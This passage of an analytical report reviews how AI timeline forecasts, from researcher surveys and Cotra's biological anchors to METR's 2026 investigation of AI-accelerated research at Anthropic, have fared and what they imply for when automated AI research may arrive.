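The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three points on a curve, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's points, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. For the 2016 survey this method gives 2061, while the typical respondent's answer of 40 years gives 2056. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. This may be why different publications give 2059 and 2060 for the 2022 survey.

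It would therefore be a mistake to read 2042 as the year AI researchers expect HLMI. The changes in the dates are more informative, because the wording stayed nearly the same. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, which is good evidence that researchers came to expect faster progress.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date instead of asking people for one. Her report on "biological anchors" treated the arrival of human-level AI as a question of when somebody could afford enough computation to train it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the method, which had three steps:

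1. Estimate how much computation the training would take. Nobody knew, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs and the total performed by all animal brains during evolution, and gave each a weight.
2. Estimate how fast the available computation would grow. This depends on how much companies will spend, how quickly chips get cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same result.
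3. Find the year in which the supply catches up with the requirement.

Her median was in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, a shift of more than a decade in two years. Researchers' forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys had shifted by a year or two over six years. By November 2026 she was saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

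In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked both versions against data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and chip prices. Their main error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the true figure was about 3. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led them to expect effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it was growing 10.7-fold.

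To see the effect of such an error, suppose that human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective computation available in 2020. Reaching that level takes almost 22 years if effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 if it grows 10.7-fold. Correcting only Cotra's number for algorithms gives about 13 years. These aren't her own forecasts, because her model averaged over many possible requirements. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

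Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought narrow tests would exaggerate progress. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and recognising the images of 2012 had become easy. Astral Codex Ten adds that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider likely. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who had two more years of data than Cotra, criticised the model for using single values rather than ranges for some growth rates.

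Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can score Cotra's median yet. The reviewers are comparing it with current forecasts, which could also be wrong. They can fairly say she got one input badly wrong, because that input has now been measured.

### The researchers' near-term predictions

AI Impacts also asked researchers in 2016 about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a school essay, and analysts have since scored many of the answers. Patrick Levermore, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, did this in February 2023 using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

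Levermore (2023) judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and the researchers' forecasts had implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). The score would have been 0.27 if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. This suggests that they judged the overall speed of progress well.

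They were less good at judging which tasks would come first. Nine out of 32 is 28%, and giving every task that probability would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the researchers did. Levermore rounded many of their probabilities down, which he thinks made their score 5 to 10% worse. When he shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. A shuffled forecast is also penalised for being confident about the wrong tasks, so this comparison makes the researchers look more skilful than the first one does.

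The 2022 survey included the same tasks, and this time the researchers' forecasts were poor. By Alexander's count, AI completed nine tasks earlier than they had expected and none later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon. ChatGPT managed five of the nine about three months after the survey closed, although the median forecasts for those five had ranged from four to ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. A program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but they didn't expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

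Over those six years, the researchers' dates for the 32 tasks had slipped by a median of three years. Some of this slippage was defensible, because AI was somewhat behind the 2016 schedule before ChatGPT. Alexander suspects it also happened because a researcher who thinks a problem sounds moderately hard may say "about six years" whatever the year is. That answer happened to be right in 2016 but was far too late in 2022. If he is correct, the good score of 2016 was partly luck, and planners should have trusted the next survey less than that score seemed to justify.

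Mathematics is the clearest case of forecasts moving in the right direction but not far enough. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066. By 2022 they had moved this date to 2037. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians may need several years to check the proof, but by October the company had claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Unless nearly all of these claims fail, even the 2022 forecast was about a decade too late.

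### Forecasters who make a practice of it

People who forecast regularly and see their scores might be expected to do better than researchers answering a survey. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions and gives more weight to users with good records. The tournament had 111 questions and offered prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the predictions on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

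Most of these questions asked for a number, so Prieto used a logarithmic score. The score is higher when a forecaster puts more probability near the true value, and zero when the forecaster spreads probability evenly over the whole range. The Metaculus forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. They beat an even spread about 70% of the time. AI was either harder to forecast than most subjects or less interesting to the site's best forecasters.

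The forecasts were not biased in either direction overall, but the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Their forecasts for economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, though this could be chance. Some of the questions had little to do with AI, such as those about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Nearly all the questions closed before GPT-4 came out, so the tournament is now mainly of historical interest.

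A more recent test is the forecasting survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran for 2025. The 421 participants were mostly early in their AI careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI and two partners compared the participants' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; expert level = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
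| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

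These forecasters did well on benchmarks. They were almost exactly right about two of the five, predicted progress that was too slow on two, and predicted progress that was too fast on one. They greatly underestimated revenue, partly because their starting figure was outdated but mainly because revenue grew almost fivefold when many of them expected it to double or triple. They also expected the public to become far more worried about AI than it did.

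### Todd's comparison of October 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which asks the same questions about AI to experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who had exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months.

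He finds that the superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. The experts did better but still underestimated it. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for any of the groups. AI reached 53% a year before that date. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. Most of the panel expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had passed $100 billion by July.

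The panel was closer on how much people use AI at work. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and in Todd's view not by much. He suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. This part of the comparison is weaker, because company heads choose which predictions to make and when, while everyone on the panel answers the same questions. His rule would also have failed badly for the driverless cars that company heads promised in 2016.

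Todd also scores his own forecasts. He judges that about three of the forecasts he made for the end of 2026 in a March 2025 article are on track and that three or four were too slow. The outcomes of three of his formal forecasts for the panel fell within the ranges he had given, while two forecasts were far too slow. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He blames most of his early errors on not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, which often led him to choose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

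### Were most forecasters too slow?

Todd's conclusion holds for the LEAP panel's benchmark questions. The panel's misses were too large to be bad luck on individual questions, and the researchers of 2022 had made the same mistake. But the record as a whole is less one-sided than his title suggests.

A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proven wrong before the year ends only if it underestimated progress. Once a score passes 23%, for example, a December forecast of 23% is known to be too low, but a forecast of 99% could still come true. A count made in October therefore includes most of the underestimates and leaves out many of the overestimates. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by December may be one of those overestimates.

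The errors on these questions are also correlated. Nearly all the recent questions cover 2025 and 2026, so anyone who misjudged the trend that began in 2024 got many of them wrong. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, as Epoch AI found for the five in its review. If the errors on ten questions have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average gives less information than two independent questions would. The failures of 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that forecasters misjudged those two years, but much weaker evidence that forecasters always underestimate progress. The first AI Impacts survey and the Metaculus tournament as a whole showed no such bias.

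Some forecasters did not underestimate progress, even on benchmarks. The AI Digest's participants forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and AI scored 41%. Todd, forecasting in August 2025 or later, expected 32% for the end of *2026*. The two surveys may not have counted the same scores, but the difference suggests that a good forecast was possible with what people knew at the time. Epoch AI found that some forecasters who were wrong about hacking contests had reasoned from how hard the test sounded instead of extending the existing trend.

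Effects on the wider economy take longer to appear, and few forecasts of them have resolved. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, but it measures what customers pay for AI, and a company can spend heavily on AI before it produces much more or employs fewer people.

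### What benchmarks can show about general AI

People who disagree about when general AI will arrive often agree about next year's benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who expected general AI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial part of their disagreement is whether high scores bring general AI much closer. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 did forecast higher scores than the rest, but they were slightly less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

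By Bayes' rule, a result that both sides of a dispute expected can't settle it. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. She thinks benchmark scores had a 90% chance of rising as fast as they did if it will arrive by then, and a 70% chance if it won't. Seeing the scores rise should increase her estimate to 24%. Counting ten benchmarks that rose together as independent evidence would wrongly increase it to 76%.

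The tests also leave out much of what a general AI would have to do. RE-Bench's problems come with clear goals and quick feedback, whereas a real research project can involve millions of lines of code and months without a clear sign of success. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that METR's measure mostly covers software and research engineering, and usually reports the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. Tasks that AI completes 80% of the time are about a quarter as long, and those it completes reliably enough to work unsupervised are far shorter still.

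Benchmarks are more useful for ruling forecasts out. A forecaster who put general AI decades away because she expected AI to struggle with advanced mathematics until the 2050s no longer has that reason, and should move her date earlier. She would have much less to change if she had expected AI to master mathematics early but remain poor at running a project.

For a safety measure, the best forecasts to score would be about the danger it guards against. The AI Digest survey included three such questions, which asked whether OpenAI would, during 2025, raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions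 are too few to judge anyone's skill, and OpenAI's own decisions partly determined the answers. The largest miss was on weapons. Many forecasters had considered whether AI could invent a new threat, and had not expected it to give real help to people with only basic training.

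## From o3 to METR's report on Anthropic, 2024–2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have published their expected dates for general AI for years, usually with reasons. During 2025, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median from 2027 to the end of 2030, and Lifland moved his from 2032 to the start of 2035. By November 2026, both had reversed course and expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. Much of the evidence behind these changes came from METR, first its measurements of time horizons and then its report on Anthropic.

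### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The tasks must range from trivial to very hard so that one scale can cover both old and new models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR's first version combined three sets of tasks. One had 66 tasks that took people one to 30 seconds, and another had problems on which experts could spend eight hours.

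The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points put b at about 0.58, and the curve then gives a 95% horizon of less than two minutes.

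METR had few long tasks at the time, so the upper end of its range for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours. In January 2026 it released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new version, puts the growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Going from five hours to a working month takes five doublings, so the steeper trend shortens the wait from about three years to a year and a half.

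The commentary also predicts that the pace will slow. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but they can't keep doing so once it makes up a large share of their computing budget.

Even an exact measurement of the horizon would not give a date for general AI. Second Thoughts complained that readers had taken METR's first study as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years, though the study said little about that. Kokotajlo and Lifland do use the horizon to forecast dates, but they have to guess what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, and they admit that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

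### o3, AI 2027 and GPT-5

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that it solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around that time, Lifland moved his median for general AI from 2035 to 2032. He cited early results from a forecasting model he was building and better scores than he had expected on the research tasks in RE-Bench.

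Two months later Kokotajlo moved his date in the other direction, from 2027 to 2028. He was persuaded by Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic, who had estimated when AI would reach top scores on research benchmarks and then added time for what the benchmarks leave out. Neither man named o3 among his reasons. A forecast of general AI in 2027 already depended on results like o3's, so there was little reason to bring the date forward when they appeared.

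In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described step by step how AI might progress from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It became the best-known scenario of its kind. Its timeline was faster than its authors' median forecasts; Kokotajlo's was by then 2028 and Lifland's 2031. The authors have said that 2027 was close to the mode, the single most likely date, for most of them. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its mode is well before its median, so someone can think 2027 the most likely year and still think general AI will probably come later.

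Forecasters then moved their dates later. In July 2025 METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. Lifland moved his median to 2033, partly because of this result and partly because he had corrected errors in the forecasting model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, roughly continued the existing trend, but a forecaster with a median of 2028 had expected the trend to steepen. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029, saying that he broadly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had just reassessed his own dates in light of GPT-5.

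In November, Lifland moved his estimate to 2035 because early results from a new version of the group's model pointed to later dates. The table gives the two men's medians for general AI, which they now call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
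| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July – August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The last row applies the shift of "about 1.5 years" that they reported in April to their January dates.

In July 2026, the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, between Kokotajlo's April date and Lifland's. But the Metaculus question uses a different test, which includes assembling a model car, so the forecast partly depends on progress in robotics. The site's median for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests, was August 2028. Lifland had forecast 2041 on that question in 2020.

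Around the turn of the year, the Guardian, the Washington Post and other papers reported that *AI 2027* had pushed back its date. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that their dates had become later but objected to how the articles measured the change. Some of the articles implied that the group had once been confident of 2027. Several compared the scenario's date, which was roughly a mode, with a median from the new model. They also attributed this median to Kokotajlo, although the model's website used Lifland's settings by default. Compared like for like, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months, which is a large change but much smaller than the gap between the scenario's date and Lifland's median.

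### The earlier dates of April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward in April 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed that METR's time horizon doubled every five and a half months. After Time Horizon 1.1 and the results of several new models, Kokotajlo reduced this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo had also thought that AI would need an 80% horizon of three years to replace programmers, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

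By then the group was mainly forecasting an *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It should arrive before a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which must also be better than people at deciding what to investigate.

| Capability | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
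| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's own date was earlier because he also used other methods and expected AI to speed up its own improvement.

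The date depends heavily on the starting value. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR's follow-up to its 2025 trial found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, and starting from 1.04 delays the date to the spring of 2030. METR (2026) warned that the follow-up probably understated the benefit, because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI.

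Lifland and his co-authors accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate. They argue that this bias matters less for the doubling time, because a constant exaggeration barely changes the growth rate. But the bias may not have stayed constant, because as programmers hand over more of their work to AI, they become less able to estimate how long it would have taken them.

In August all three authors' forecasts covered a wide range of dates. Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Given those odds, a planner whose safety measure took ten months, and who would act on a 10% chance of being late, should have started in August, even though Lifland's median date was more than three years away.

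### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's investigation at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The investigators received benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, code written and spending on AI agents. They interviewed about 15 employees and worked most closely with two whom they considered the company's best-informed researchers on the subject. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models. Anthropic also held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

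METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The figure compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Taking its other evidence into account, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

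Outsiders could not have obtained the same result, because it depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that these are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was a quarter higher, the acceleration is about 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

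METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about this figure, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Employees said that AI mainly assisted human researchers and seldom contributed entirely on its own.

In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, and found problems with the survey's sample size and questions. To avoid surveys, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as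 in 2021–2024. Given that figure, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant one, but said its understanding had changed several times during the investigation and that it was not confident. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR judged that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, though they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

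METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, and readers cannot check the 80% estimate themselves.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping technical methods secret, but a less convincing one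 for withholding measurements of how much each bottleneck has slowed the company, which governments would need to judge how much time they have.

### From twice the pace to a superhuman researcher

Lifland and Kokotajlo's group needed to know how much of the acceleration came from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast. The group used 1.7 and calculated that it put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. If METR's central estimate had been 1.4, the same calculation would have given 1.3.

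Speeding up progress by 1.7 times is much harder than making researchers 1.7 times as productive, because they also need computers for their experiments, and AI does not supply more of those. If progress depends equally on labour and compute, growing with the square root of each, researchers would have to be almost three times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast. If they were 12 times as productive, as the Slack polls suggest, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast, well above METR's estimate.

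Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when a SAR would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed down.

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
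| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The group regards "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, as the main thing that AI still lacks. The straight-line method assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, and two of its variants still give dates in 2027. This makes the forecast less fragile than one that depended entirely on an explosive feedback loop.

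The methods give similar dates partly because they use some of the same evidence. Most start from data about Anthropic, much of it from the company's employees or its own ratings. If Anthropic's figures overstate what AI contributes, several of these dates will be too early.

### What a 4% surprise means

The February 2027 date comes from the model the group was already using, which simulates AI progress many times under different assumptions, such as how useful research taste is. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of the runs had a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Keeping only the runs that match METR's figure is a correct use of Bayes' rule *if* the model is sound and the figure is right.

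Both conditions are doubtful, as a worked example shows. Suppose there was an 80% chance beforehand that the model was sound. A sound model means a 4% chance of a speed-up this large, and an unsound one means a 30% chance. Suppose also that METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if the true speed-up was smaller. After METR's report, the probabilities are:

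| | METR's figure is right | METR's figure is too high |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sound | 16% | 47% |
| The model is unsound | 29% | 9% |

The filtered forecast assumes that METR's measurement is right and the model is sound (the top left cell), which has a probability of only 16%. The most likely explanation is that the model was sound and the measurement was too high, but this depends on METR's error rate. If METR would report such a figure by mistake only 2% of the time, the chance that its figure is right rises from 45% to 80%. Most of that increase goes to the bottom left cell, where the model is unsound, and the top left cell rises only to 28%. Better evidence for the speed-up would therefore also be evidence against the model used to convert it into a date of February 2027.

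In a second version, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This gave later dates, because most of the runs kept in the first version rose from a lower speed-up in May to 1.7 in November, and so were accelerating more sharply. The simpler methods don't depend on the model being sound, but they too require accurate measurements.

### Reasons to expect a later date

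One reason for doubt is that Anthropic may have been catching up. A company that is behind its competitors can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have shown to work, so its scores rise faster than the industry's. Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public data. METR's figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, which is consistent with his view. Catching up is a weaker explanation for the most recent progress, because Anthropic's models were by then among the best and it had fewer competitors to learn from.

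Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one such input, the growth of training compute. A company can also buy more data, run more experiments and hire more researchers, and the redacted evidence might show how much these contributed.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from AI's performance on real research tasks. Naam calculates that AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Extrapolating from benchmarks would put the OpenAI figure at nearly nine hours, 33 times as long. He adds that the actual figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied. If this continues, progress on the benchmarks will matter less and less to research.

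Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a different account of the gap. It estimates that AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's work, the horizon is still a third to a half as long as on METR's, and that difference did not seem to be growing quickly. Redwood and Naam may disagree partly because Redwood compares 50% horizons and Naam compares 80% horizons. Both accounts imply that scores on benchmarks of easily checked problems can rise much faster than AI's usefulness in research.

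In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date, to four measures of AI capability. It repeatedly fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted later data. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best across those three. In that fit, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

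The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their training on that kind of work. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch's results show that a new training method can accelerate progress, which then continues at a steady, faster rate. A second such change in late 2025 could explain much of what METR measured, even if AI had not started to speed up its own development in a lasting way.

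Before METR's report, even observers who expected fast progress doubted that AI was already having a large effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Second Thoughts quoted the AI Futures Project's own estimate, from earlier in the year, that uplift was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that point. A speed-up five months ahead of the scenario by November would be a remarkable reversal. The reversal may be real, but it could also reflect how hard uplift is to measure.

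### Mowshowitz's two complaints

Zvi Mowshowitz's first complaint was that people should have changed their dates before METR's report. He points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and later raised the estimate to 1.7. But many people had good reason not to take Anthropic's word for it, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and rapid progress would appeal to investors. These people learned from METR's report that an outside group had seen the data and broadly agreed.

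His second complaint was that some people had then gone too far and were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, when a small difference in the rate of acceleration could change the date a great deal. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while Lifland and colleagues think it likely. Mowshowitz would still be surprised to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further, saying that AI might take over within six to 12 months on the current path and calling for a pause.

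For many safety measures, the decision is the same whether we use Lifland's forecast or Mowshowitz's. If a measure takes a year, and a one-in-five chance of being late is enough to justify starting it, it should start now on either man's numbers. The disagreement matters for measures that are worthwhile only if a SAR in 2027 is more likely than not. Mowshowitz argues that a plan should not assume there is more time than that, but should still work if there is.

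### Predictions that could settle the matter

No company is likely to dismiss its researchers to test whether it has a SAR, so forecasters will need indirect evidence. The most direct evidence available will be the rate of progress on Anthropic's index, if Anthropic continues to share it. If the rate is still about twice the old one in the summer of 2027, the forecast of February 2027 will have failed, but the straight-line extrapolations could still be right. If the rate falls back towards the old one, all the forecasts that depend on the recent acceleration lasting will need later dates.

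Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out. On that trend, Claude would be leading the research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues' individual estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. If it doesn't arrive by then, that would be weak evidence against the 35% estimate and somewhat stronger evidence against the 65% one.

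Naam's measure can also test the sceptics' view. If OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks starts from 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach about three hours by the end of 2027. If it is still under an hour then, that would be strong evidence that benchmarks had exaggerated progress in research.

In 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this prediction precise enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is later, in March 2028.

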